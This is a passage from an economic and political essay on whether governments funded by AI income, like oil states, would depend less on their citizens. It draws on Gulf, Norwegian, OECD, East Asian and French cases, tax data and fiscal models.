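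Differences of about 5 percentage points are too small to support the whole theory, but they are consistent with taxes being one of several reasons why people watch their governments.

### Citizens and foreigners in the Gulf

Of all countries, the Gulf monarchies depend least on their citizens' work and taxes. Foreigners hold more than nine in ten private-sector jobs in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kuwait, while most employed citizens work for the state. The figures below are approximate because Qatar and the UAE seldom publish how many citizens they have.

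| | Residents | Share who are citizens | National elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 3 million | 10–12% | One, in 2021, for two-thirds of the Shura Council. A referendum ended them in 2024. |
| UAE | 11 million | 10–12% | For half of an advisory council. Rulers choose who may vote. |
| Kuwait | 5 million | about 30% | For parliament since 1963. The emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. |

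Citizens of all three countries pay no income tax on their wages. They get free schooling and healthcare, cheap electricity and help with housing, and many can expect a government job. In January 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir announced that every citizen would receive 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food. Officially, the handouts marked national anniversaries. Later that year, Qatar raised the basic pay of its civil servants by 60 per cent.

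Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote helps to explain these gifts. In the earlier invented example, the elite had to concede the vote because it could pay each household only £1,000 in a dangerous year. With £3,110 per household, it could have prevented the revolt and kept all its power, and oil gives some rulers that much to spend.

The small number of citizens keeps this affordable. Kuwait pumped more than 500 barrels of oil per citizen in 2024, while Nigeria pumped about two per person. Even if Nigeria's government had spent all its money honestly, it could not have bought consent with benefits as generous as Kuwait's. A government that lived on AI income would also spend less to satisfy a smaller population, but its citizens would have no way to make it pay.

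Kuwait shows that citizens can keep considerable political power without funding the state, but can also lose it easily. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers relied on money from merchants, who in 1938 forced them to accept an elected council that lasted a few months. Oil ended this dependence, yet Kuwait adopted a constitution with an elected parliament in 1962. Iraq had recently claimed the country as its own, and the ruling family had good reason to want loyal citizens. For decades the parliament questioned ministers and blocked laws. The government then suspended it, and has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage.

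The rulers still want their citizens to serve as soldiers. Qatar and the UAE introduced conscription for men in 2014, and Kuwait restored it in 2017. If their armies came to rely on machines, the rulers might not need citizens for this either.

Foreign workers, by contrast, have very little leverage, even though the economy would stop without them. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer. Foreigners cannot vote, and rulers can deport them. When construction workers in the UAE went on strike for better pay in 2013, the authorities deported hundreds of them. Contractors could hire replacements from South Asia within weeks.

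Most improvements in migrant workers' conditions have come from foreign pressure. In 2020 Qatar let workers change jobs without their employer's permission and announced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, after years of foreign criticism of its preparations for the football World Cup. In 2018 the Philippines stopped sending new workers to Kuwait after the killing of a Filipina maid there. Within months Kuwait signed an agreement that let Filipino domestic workers keep their passports and phones. By withholding thousands of maids, the Philippine government could make demands that a single maid could not, since she would have lost her visa if she refused to work.

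Fertility has fallen below replacement in India and the Philippines, two of the countries that send many of these workers. With fewer young people there, replacements could eventually become harder to find and the pay of those who still go could rise, but cleaning robots and self-driving taxis would cancel that gain.

The Gulf is only a partial test of what oil does to politics, because its ruling families governed long before their countries sold any oil, and British protection helped to keep them in power. The Gulf does show that a government can treat a small citizenry generously for decades without depending on its taxes or giving it political power.

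### Norway's taxpayers

Norway had been a democracy for decades when oil companies found its first large oil field in 1969. Nearly all men had gained the vote in 1898 and women in 1913. Voters and civil servants already expected the state to account for its money, and no ruler could simply keep the new income.

Norway's later policies matter as much as its head start. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad and is now worth roughly $2 trillion. As a rule, the government may spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year, or nearly $11,000 per Norwegian. Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25 per cent value-added tax, so every government has to persuade them that it is spending their money well.

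Norway's case fits the estimate by Prichard and colleagues that democracies are safer when most of their revenue comes from taxes. But one country's experience is not enough to tell whether Norway was protected by its early democracy, its honest officials or its taxes. Having elections before the oil money arrives is evidently not enough. Venezuela had been a democracy since 1958 when it took control of its oil industry in 1976. Its governments spent the money as it came in, and the country became an autocracy in the twenty-first century.

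### How far AI income resembles oil income

AI income fits one part of Beblawi's definition of a rentier state very well, because few people would produce it. A data centre that does the work of 100,000 clerks may employ a few hundred people. The other parts of the definition fit less well.

The biggest difference from oil states is ownership. Private companies own the leading AI systems, much as foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found no harm to democracy from oil in that period. A government would start to resemble an oil state only if it took over the AI companies or taxed them heavily.

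A government may have to tax AI companies heavily if people are to share in the gains. Suppose a government spends £1,000 billion a year and the AI companies it can tax earn profits of £500 billion. A tax of 25 per cent would cover an eighth of its budget, and Norway's oil rate of 78 per cent would cover 39 per cent. The higher rate could pay for generous benefits, but it would also make the government less dependent on other taxpayers. Norway dealt with this by saving its oil money and continuing to tax people, which is harder to do when people have lost the wages they paid tax on.

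Private ownership could also change whom the government listens to. If governments answer to those who fund them, a state that gets 39 per cent of its budget from four companies has a strong reason to please them. Just as residents of Kananga could ask for better roads before they paid, an AI company could ask for weaker safety rules or cheaper electricity.

An AI company can demand more from a government if it can easily leave. An oil company cannot take an oil field with it, so a government can tax the field at 78 per cent and still expect the company to produce oil. An AI company can copy a trained model to another country in hours and serve its old customers from there. It cannot move its buildings and power lines, so a government could tax existing data centres heavily for a while, but the company might build the next ones abroad. Governments could weaken the threat of leaving by agreeing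 on a common minimum tax.

Many countries may have no large AI company to tax. They would resemble countries that import oil, because their firms would pay for AI services and the profits would go abroad. Their governments would still need to tax their own people, who would be earning less. Those citizens would keep more leverage over their government than Kuwaitis have over theirs, but their government would provide them with much less.

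Oil and AI also differ in who buys them. Kuwait sells most of its oil abroad, so its ruler can grow rich whether or not Kuwaitis prosper. A company that sells AI tutors to British families needs those families to have money, so it might oppose policies that would make them poor. This gives people some protection while they earn their own living, but much less if they live on benefits. As Drago and Laine point out, a company gains nothing by paying taxes so that people can buy its goods.

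AI also differs from oil in how long a government would depend on the few workers who produce its income. The Shah's government could not quickly replace striking oil workers. Data centre technicians and chip factory engineers could have similar power during the change to an economy run by AI, particularly if low birth rates made them scarce. They would keep this power until machines could do their work.

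## Public accounts: who pays for the state as workers grow scarce

Unlike Kuwait, rich democracies fund their governments mostly by taxing what people earn and spend, so a shrinking workforce directly threatens their budgets. The figures below, from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), give each tax's share of total tax revenue in 2023, the latest year with full data for all these countries.

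| | OECD average | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 39.1% | 38.4% |
| Taxes on consumption | 31.3% | 16.6% | 20.3% | 26.7% |
| Tax on company profits | 11.9% | 8.6% | 13.9% | 6.0% |
| Property and other taxes | 7.7% | 11.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| Total tax as a share of GDP | 33.7% | 25.6% | 33.7% | 37.3% |

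Workers and employers pay social security contributions on wages, mostly for pensions and healthcare. Together with personal income tax, these contributions bring in about half of all revenue on average, and nearly two-thirds in the United States and Germany.

In 29 countries that the OECD (2025) examined, employees' pay provided about 70 per cent of income tax, while dividends, rents and other capital income provided about 6 per cent. The self-employed and pensioners paid the rest. If the same proportions hold across the OECD, taxes on employees' pay provide about 42 per cent of all revenue, three and a half times as much as the tax on company profits. People also pay most consumption taxes out of their wages and pensions.

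Governments have recently relied more on workers for revenue. In 2025, taxes and contributions on a single worker with average pay reached 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing them, the highest since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). The OECD (2025) attributes the higher tax rates on labour to spending pressures.

Drago and Laine suggested watching for a rise in corporate taxes' share of revenue as a sign of the intelligence curse. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that this share averaged 17.3 per cent across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, up from 12.3 per cent in 2000. Most of this rise came before companies could buy capable AI, so a further rise would be weak evidence of the curse unless wage taxes were also falling.

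### What ageing will cost

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people of retirement age for each person of working age. The OECD's 2025 review of pensions put the average for its members at 0.33 and projected 0.52 by 2050. Each older person would then have fewer than two people of working age to support them, down from three. Statistics Korea projects that South Korea's ratio will pass 1 by 2072.

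The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the official US forecaster, expects spending on Social Security (the public pension scheme) and the main health programmes to rise from 11.9 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 15.5 per cent over its long-term projection, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Spending on Social Security and Medicare, the health scheme for older people, already exceeds payroll taxes and premiums by 2.7 per cent of GDP. The CBO expects this gap to average 5.2 per cent of GDP between 2047 and 2056, and the pension scheme's reserves to run out in 2032. It has also cut its forecast of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

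The European Commission projects a smaller increase in age-related spending in the European Union, of 1.2 per cent of GDP between 2022 and 2070 (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, 2026). One reason is that many European governments have already raised pension ages or made future pensions less generous.

Without AI, these pressures would make each worker more valuable to the treasury. If a pension costs £15,000 a year, each person of working age must pay about £5,000 towards pensions at a dependency ratio of 0.33 and £7,800 at 0.52. A government therefore loses more when a young engineer emigrates, and has more reason to persuade her to stay with a good school or a cheap flat.

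### A solvent state that needs workers less

A government is solvent if it can pay its bills, and dependent on workers if it could not pay them without workers' taxes. AI can affect solvency and dependence on workers very differently.

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 35 per cent and capital income at 25 per cent:

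revenue = 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 21 + 10 = 31

Workers provide 68 per cent of this revenue. AI then replaces many of them, and their part of income falls to 30:

revenue = 0.35 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 10.5 + 17.5 = 28

The government has lost less than a tenth of its revenue, but workers now provide only 38 per cent of it. If they withheld a third of their taxes, the government would lose about 13 per cent of its revenue, compared with 23 per cent before. The government could bring revenue back to 31 by raising the tax on capital income to 29.3 per cent, but the workers' share would then fall to 34 per cent. If AI also made the economy 50 per cent larger, revenue would reach 42 with no change in tax rates, so the government would have more revenue than it did originally while depending much less on workers.

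The table applies the same tax rates to the island from the economic models, first with 1,000 workers and then with 700, to show what a shortage of workers adds. It treats income from rented machines as capital income. In the last column, a foreign company owns the machines and pays the island no tax.

| | 1,000 workers, no machines | 700 workers, no machines | 700 workers, local machines | 700 workers, foreign machines |
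|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | £14.0 million | £11.0 million | £9.8 million | £9.8 million |
| Tax on capital income | £5.0 million | £3.9 million | £8.0 million | £5.0 million |
| Total revenue | £19.0 million | £15.0 million | £17.8 million | £14.8 million |
| Workers' share of revenue | 74% | 74% | 55% | 66% |

The shortage costs the island £4 million in revenue, just when it has pensions to pay. Local machines recover 70 per cent of that loss, which helps explain why Carvalho expects governments of ageing countries to treat AI as a lifeline. The shortage alone doesn't change workers' share of revenue, but the machines reduce it to 55 per cent. Falling births therefore give a government a reason to automate, and automation, rather than the shortage itself, makes the government less dependent on workers.

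### Whether AI will rescue ageing budgets

Optimists expect AI to make the economy grow fast enough to pay for pensions. The Trump administration assumes growth of 3 per cent a year, where others assume 2 per cent. It projects that this growth, together with tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit within ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office is much more cautious and expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which would make output 1 per cent higher by 2036.

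*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates what larger gains would do to American federal debt if Congress did not change tax and spending policy. Debt is now 101 per cent of GDP.

| Effect of AI over 30 years | Gain in GDP | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| The CBO's own forecast | included | 175% |
| Everyone's income grows in proportion | 16% | 136% |
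| Only the richest fifth gain | 16% | 126% |
| Only owners of capital in the richest fifth gain | 35% | 126% |
| Workers and owners in the richest fifth gain | 35% | 81% |

In the last two rows the economy grows equally fast, but debt is 45 percentage points higher when all the gains go to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 15 per cent of extra capital income, compared with 25.9 per cent of the richest fifth's overall income. Doubling AI's boost to productivity growth therefore doesn't reduce the debt any further when capital owners take all the gains.

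Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. When everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower than in the CBO's forecast. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those points and extra revenue for only 2. American pensions rise with prices after a person retires, so faster wage growth does not raise the pensions of existing retirees. Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he neither expects nor recommends that politicians let this happen without responding.

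Pessimists start from the fact that most governments tax wages more heavily than capital. Bastani and colleagues put the average rates in the European Union at 37.0 per cent on labour and 19.6 per cent on capital income. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points, so the government loses:

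(37.0% − 19.6%) × 4.5 = 0.8 per cent of national income

This loss is relative to the size of the economy; total revenue still rises. The effect on the deficit depends on how much public services grow. If schools and hospitals grow as much as people want, by 11.3 per cent, the deficit rises by 0.87 per cent of national income, about two-thirds of the cost of ageing that the European Commission expects by 2070. If services do not grow, the deficit falls by 1.54 per cent of national income. If they grow by 7.3 per cent, it stays the same.

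The two forecasts therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, AI helps the budget if pensioners and patients accept a smaller share of a larger economy, but helps much less, or does harm, if they insist on keeping their share. The IMF's hopes for AI likewise depend on spending rising more slowly than revenue. Whether people can insist depends partly on their bargaining power, which neither set of estimates includes.

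Neither set of estimates covers an economy run by AI. In the most extreme of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, about 6 per cent of workers lose their place in the labour market over three decades. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF exercise in which participants considered faster change, over five years. They worried that revenue from wages would shrink while the need for benefits grew, and that insurance tied to a job would protect fewer people. Japan and Germany, which get almost two-fifths of their revenue from social security contributions, would be especially exposed.

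### Taxes for an economy without much paid work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what governments could tax if machines could do almost all valuable work. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.) They derive a ceiling on what taxes on labour can raise:

maximum revenue from labour, as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + e × s)

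Here s is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people cut their working hours when taxes rise. With e at 0.5, the ceiling on wage-tax revenue is 46 per cent of output when labour earns 60 per cent, 26 per cent when it earns 30 per cent, and under 10 per cent when it earns 10 per cent. Reaching these ceilings would take tax rates of 77 to 95 per cent. OECD governments collect about 34 per cent of GDP, so taxes on wages alone could not raise that much once labour's share had fallen to 30 per cent.

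Korinek and Lockwood recommend replacing wage taxes with consumption taxes as long as people still buy most of what the economy produces. A 25 per cent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth, because £100 then buys only £80 worth of goods. Owners of AI companies pay the tax when they spend their money, and it does not discourage them from saving. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace every tax in the United States.

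Consumption taxes would raise little revenue if AI companies reinvested nearly everything and their owners already had all they wanted. The government would then have to tax the companies' capital, deciding each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent.

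Suppose AI capital worth £100 billion grows to £120 billion in a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax brings in £4.8 billion and leaves £115.2 billion to grow. An 11 per cent tax, which Korinek and Lockwood calculate for people who care more about evening out their living standards over time, brings in £13.2 billion and leaves £106.8 billion. If growth before tax stays at 20 per cent a year, the 4 per cent tax brings in more each year from year 15.

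The calculation assumes a government that wants to spend the money on its people. It helps estimate how much such a government could afford, but it gives no reason to expect one, because Korinek and Lockwood's model has no elections or protests that could make a government share.

### What higher taxes on capital or computing would leave people

Taxing capital more heavily is the most direct way to replace lost wage taxes. Some business leaders support it out of caution. Dynan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned billionaires that if they rejected a good version of progressive taxation they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". His argument resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, and both would be weaker if automated police made mobs less dangerous.

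Such taxes are hard to collect, partly because companies can move abroad, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that many of them will require international cooperation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports doubts about whether officials could define a robot well enough to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing computing equipment while people still account for most consumption, because the tax would discourage useful investment. They would rather tax rents, such as monopoly profits, but officials cannot easily distinguish these from the returns on risky investments that succeeded.

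Only a few companies pay a tax on computing, so relying on it for revenue leaves ordinary citizens almost nothing to withhold. The tax could still preserve some of their leverage at work by slowing their replacement. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Korinek and Lockwood also describe research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on taxes that push inventors towards tools that make workers more valuable. In the bakery example, such a tax would favour software that helps the driver over a van that needs no driver. This method stops working once labour has lost most of its value, so it best suits the years when workers are scarce and firms are still deciding what to automate.

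### What consumption taxes would leave people

Consumption taxes keep almost everyone paying tax, but how much leverage this gives people depends largely on where they get the money they spend. A nurse who earns £30,000 and spends all of it pays £6,000 under a 25 per cent consumption tax, funded by her work. If she loses her job and receives a benefit of £20,000, she still pays £4,000 when she spends it, but this only returns a fifth of the treasury's own money. Supporting her costs the treasury £16,000 net, so she cannot threaten it by refusing to spend.

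Under a consumption tax, people with savings or dividends would still bring the state new money when they spend. Such taxes therefore preserve some leverage for citizens with their own incomes, but very little for those who live on benefits. De la Cuesta and colleagues argued that people also notice these taxes less.

### Public funds and personal shares

Governments could also give the public a stake in AI companies instead of taxing their earnings. A public wealth fund would hold the shares on everyone's behalf. Governments could build the fund with an equity tax, which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to levy this tax on companies that make generative AI, which produces text and images. If a company with 95 million shares issued 5 million more to the fund, the public would own 5 per cent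 of the company.

Korinek and Lockwood like such funds partly because they work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but the state can still tax wages. If AI replaces most workers, the fund earns a lot just as wage taxes disappear.

A public fund does less for bargaining power. It gives the government income that no citizen has to hand over, so it carries some of the dangers of oil money, and citizens depend on politicians to pay them. Alaska has an oil fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Residents could not withhold anything in return except their votes. (In 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore it.)

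Shares that people own are harder to take away than government payments, because a government would have to seize private property instead of passing a smaller budget. Korinek and Lockwood call this approach Universal Basic Capital. It also strengthens the bargaining position of people who still work, since someone with savings can hold out longer against an employer. Shareholders can also vote on how a company behaves, though millions of small owners would have to organise to get a board's attention.

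The difficulty with giving people shares in AI companies is that each person would get too little to replace a wage. Suppose the companies are worth £5 trillion and a government distributes a tenth of their shares among 50 million people. Each person gets shares worth £10,000, which pay £400 a year at a return of 4 per cent. To replace a wage of £30,000, each would need £750,000. With half as many people, each would get twice as much, but the shares would still have to become almost 40 times as valuable. Poor people might also sell early, as many Russians did in the 1990s when the government gave them vouchers for shares in state companies. A rule against selling would prevent that, but it would also stop workers from selling shares to support themselves during a strike.

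Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Such a clause would have some value if courts can enforce it. Otherwise the company can drop it, which is also the weakness of the elite's promise of payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

Of these options, personal shares would give people the most bargaining power per pound distributed, while a public fund would be easier to build and to protect from early sales. Either would take years to grow, so it matters when governments start. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that governments have changed how they raise money after earlier economic upheavals, but sometimes did so late.

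### Countries that host no AI companies

Most of these proposals assume that a government can tax the companies or take some of their shares, but many governments could do neither. The IMF's overview *Artificial Intelligence* warns that countries are coming to depend on a few leading models and on computing power that many economies cannot match.

In the last column of the island table, the £12 million that employers pay for foreign machines leaves the island untaxed. Revenue is £14.8 million, slightly less than if employers had rented no machines. Bastani and colleagues find a similar danger in their much more detailed model. When foreigners own the new capital, the deficit can rise even if public services do not grow, because money paid abroad is not subject to the consumption tax and may not be subject to the tax on capital income either.

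Such a government can tax AI where people use it. Korinek and Lockwood favour charging value-added tax on AI services that households buy, which needs no cooperation from the country where the AI company is based. But they would exempt business use to avoid discouraging production, and most of the work that AI takes over is done for businesses.

On the island, taxing business use would help workers more than the treasury. Suppose the government charges a 10 per cent levy and the foreign company passes it on in full, so a machine costs £44,000 a year. Employers then rent about 51 machines instead of 300, and the wage rises to £44,000. Revenue is £15.1 million, a little more than without the levy, and workers pay 71 per cent of it. Output falls by 17 per cent, and the island's owners of capital lose about £3.5 million. A government that hosts no AI companies may therefore have a financial reason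 to keep its people in work, which a government that hosts them lacks. It could not do so for long if its firms had to compete with automated rivals abroad.

Governments could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund already does. This is easiest for countries that have money to invest. Greece or Colombia would have to borrow or raise taxes first. The government of the country where the companies are based could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. A country that relied on American AI shares to pay pensions would have to consider that risk before it quarrelled with the US government.

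## Government policy and elections in ageing countries

A government that expected machines to replace its people would have little financial reason to pay for more births. South Korea, Japan and China all pay people to have children, and they also fund robots and AI. Their budgets are one kind of evidence about whether governments still think they need people. Another is how governments treat retired people, who vote but mostly no longer work.

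### Paying for children, migrants and machines

| | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for parents | 1 million won (about $700) a month in a child's first year, half that in the second | 10,000 to 30,000 yen (about $65 to $200) a month until 18 | 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year until age 3, from 2025 |
| Foreigners | Quota for the main low-skilled work visa: 130,000 in 2025, 80,000 in 2026 | 2.3 million foreign workers in 2024, 2.6 million in 2025 | About 850,000 foreign residents in 2020 |
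| Public money for AI and robots | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026 | About 390 billion yen ($2.5 billion) in fiscal 2026 for AI models, data and robots | A state-backed technology fund of about 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over 20 years, announced in 2025 |
| Births | 238,000 in 2024, about 254,000 in 2025 | 727,000 in 2023, 686,000 in 2024 | 9.5 million in 2024, 7.9 million in 2025 |

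Only South Korea has seen births rise for more than a year. It recorded 170,079 births between January and July 2026, 14.7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to La Vie Zine's *South Korea unveils five-year population strategy targeting jobs, senior poverty* (2026). The payments may have helped, but couples were also having weddings postponed during the pandemic, and the fairly large generation born in the early 1990s had reached its early thirties. Later generations are much smaller, so births could fall again even if each woman has slightly more children.

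Japan's government added about 3.6 trillion yen a year to its spending on families from 2024, but births have kept falling. Since April 2026, it has collected part of the money through a levy on health insurance. China pays parents 10,800 yuan per child over three years, about 2 per cent of the 538,000 yuan that the YuWa Population Research Institute in Beijing estimated it takes to raise a child to adulthood.

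Immigration is where governments most openly treat machines and people as substitutes. Japan sets a limit for each industry on one of its main work visas, and calculates it roughly like this:

limit = expected shortage of workers − workers saved by better technology − extra recruits at home

If builders expect to be short of 100,000 people, new equipment does the work of 40,000 and firms find 35,000 more at home, the limit is 25,000. Better robots would lower the limit directly, as Drago and Laine expected AI to do. The limits are still high. In January 2026 Japan's cabinet agreed to admit up to 1.23 million people on this visa and a new trainee visa by March 2029, although a party campaigning on the slogan "Japanese First" had made large gains the previous summer.

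China admits very few foreigners. When it created a visa for young science graduates in 2025, many Chinese complained online that their own graduates could not find jobs. China relies far more on machines than on immigrants. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Machines have not always reduced the demand for workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) studied Japanese nursing homes, many of which had bought robots with local subsidies. Homes with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Their regular nurses earned less per month, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts. Most of the robots lifted or monitored residents and still needed a person beside them.

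### What leaders say about AI and low births

No leader of the three countries seems to have said that AI makes low birth rates acceptable. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, came closest in 2016, when he told an audience in New York that the country's demography was "not an onus, but a bonus" because it would push firms to adopt robots and AI. But his government was also trying to raise the fertility rate to 1.8. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in 2023 that the quality of a population matters as well as its size, and two years later his government introduced the payments to parents.

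In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, announced a five-year population strategy with no target for the fertility rate. Earlier governments had aimed for 1.5 and then for 1. The new goals are to raise the youth employment rate to 50 per cent and cut poverty among older people to 30 per cent by 2030. Lee called AI an opportunity to redesign employment and education, as reported in IANS's *South Korean President Lee calls for restructuring social system* (2026).

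This could be an early sign of a government that cares less about population numbers, but a simpler explanation is that the old targets had become embarrassing. *Lee calls for 'fundamental shift' in South Korea's population policy* (Ji, 2026) reports that Lee said two decades of heavy spending had not solved the problem. He also welcomed the recent rise in births and said that birth rates remained important.

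Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, said at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2024 that rich countries with shrinking populations could be the "big winners". He reasoned that they would adopt robots and AI fastest and would not have to find work for the people the machines replaced.

### Why these policies are weak evidence about the future

Most of this spending would make sense even to a minister who expected AI to do nearly all work by 2050. Visas mostly reflect present shortages, such as a farm's need for pickers this autumn. Payments for births take longer to add workers, since a child born in 2026 will not start work until the 2040s, but parents receive the money and vote now. Governments are also motivated partly by pride or fear of neighbouring countries. Lee has called population policy a matter of national destiny, and South Korea's army is already short of recruits.

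If there is a one in three chance that a country will still need many workers in 2050, public spending on children is sensible insurance. Governments that keep spending are therefore either unsure whether machines will replace people or have not thought about it. Their spending now is not evidence of how they would behave once they were sure.

South Korea may offer an early test of how a government spends income from AI, because demand for chips has raised its revenue. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle* (Jun, 2026) reports a proposed 2027 budget of 820.9 trillion won, up 12.8 per cent, with revenue expected to exceed spending by about 60 trillion won. The budget centres on semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. Ministers also promised some of the chip money to young people and poorer regions, according to *AI, new growth engines,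 youth welfare, regions to receive big boost* (Jun, 2026). The intelligence curse has evidently not arrived in South Korea, but it would be unlikely to while the country holds competitive elections and its firms still need staff.

### Retired people who still vote

Retirees are the best counterexample to the claim that people lose their influence when nobody needs their work. They cannot strike, armies do not recruit them, and on average they cost the treasury far more than they pay in. Yet public pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, and politicians are afraid to cut them.

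Turnout is part of the reason. If a quarter of adults are over 65 and 75 per cent of them vote, compared with 50 per cent of younger adults, the over-65s cast a third of all votes.

*Children and the Elderly* (1984), by the demographer Samuel Preston, reported that 24 per cent of older Americans and 16 per cent of children under 14 were poor in 1970. By 1982 the figures were 15 per cent and 23 per cent. If governments looked after people according to their future usefulness, children should have done better. Preston thought that votes were one reason they did not, along with changes in families. In most countries people cannot vote until they are 18, and parents are a shrinking share of the electorate.

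*Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (Poterba, 1997) compared American states between 1961 and 1991. Where the share of older residents was 10 per cent higher, spending per schoolchild was between 2 and 3 per cent lower. The gap was larger where the older residents and the children were mostly of different races. *Education Spending in an Aging America* (Harris, Evans and Schwab, 2001) compared school districts instead and found a much smaller effect. Good local schools raise house prices, so retired homeowners have a reason to pay for them.

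A larger number of old people does not mean a better pension for each of them. *Are Aging OECD Welfare States on the Path to Gerontocracy?* (Tepe and Vanhuysse, 2009) covers 18 democracies from 1980 to 2002. Ageing countries spent more on pensions in total, but the amount per older person did not rise with the total. Older voters seem to be good at protecting their existing benefits, but there is much less evidence that they can keep increasing them at everyone else's expense.

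### How French pensioners kept their increases

France shows the difference between the power to strike and the power to vote unusually clearly, because people tried both within three years.

In January 2023 President Macron's government proposed to raise the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64. The change applied only to people still working, so retired people had nothing to lose. Workers went on strike. Trains stopped, refinery staff blocked fuel deliveries, and thousands of tonnes of rubbish piled up in Paris. On 7 March the police counted 1.28 million demonstrators. Despite the strikes, the government used a clause in the constitution to pass the law without a vote, because it could not be sure of a majority in the National Assembly. It then survived a motion of no confidence by nine votes.

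A snap election in France in 2024 left no party close to a majority. That autumn the prime minister, Michel Barnier, tried to save money by delaying the yearly increase in pensions by six months. Marine Le Pen's National Rally, which has many working-class voters and wanted to win over more pensioners, demanded that he drop the delay. He offered half of what the party asked for, and in December the National Rally and the left voted him out. Pensions rose by the full 2.2 per cent in January 2025.

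His successor, François Bayrou, proposed to freeze pensions and most benefits for 2026 and lost a vote of confidence in September 2025. The next prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, proposed a freeze as well, and the Assembly rejected it. To win the Socialists' support, he agreed to suspend the increase in the retirement age until January 2028, which Parliament approved in December.

Pensioners received a 0.9 per cent increase in January 2026. On an average pension of about €1,650 a month, paid to 17 million people, that costs around €3 billion a year. The only thing pensioners might have withheld to get it was their votes.

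Voting achieved what several weeks of strikes had not. This is encouraging for people who expect to lose their jobs to machines, but one country's experience is limited evidence.

The strikes had also made the reform so unpopular that opposition parties promised to undo it, and Lecornu needed those parties' support only because the Assembly was split.

### What protects retirees besides their votes

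Retired people have several things that workers replaced by AI might lack, including savings. Americans aged 55 and over own more than 70 per cent of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. Many of them therefore pay tax, give to campaigns and can afford a lawyer.

Pensioners have also earned their claims. Workers accept paying for other people's pensions partly because they expect one themselves. Take the pension of £15,000 a year from the public accounts, which totals £300,000 over 20 years. With three workers to each pensioner, a worker pays about £5,000 a year, or £225,000 over a 45-year career. If we ignore interest and wage growth, even a 20-year-old gains from keeping the system. When the old-age dependency ratio reaches 0.52, the cost rises to £7,800 a year, and anyone with more than 38 years of work ahead will pay in more than they get back. People over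 about 27 still gain, so the pension keeps majority support, but the youngest workers now have a reason to vote against it.

Retirees' working children have their own reason to oppose pension cuts. If the state cut a widow's pension, her son might have to pay her rent. The government also needs today's 30-year-olds to keep working and paying contributions, and they may be less willing to do so if they see it break its promises to the old.

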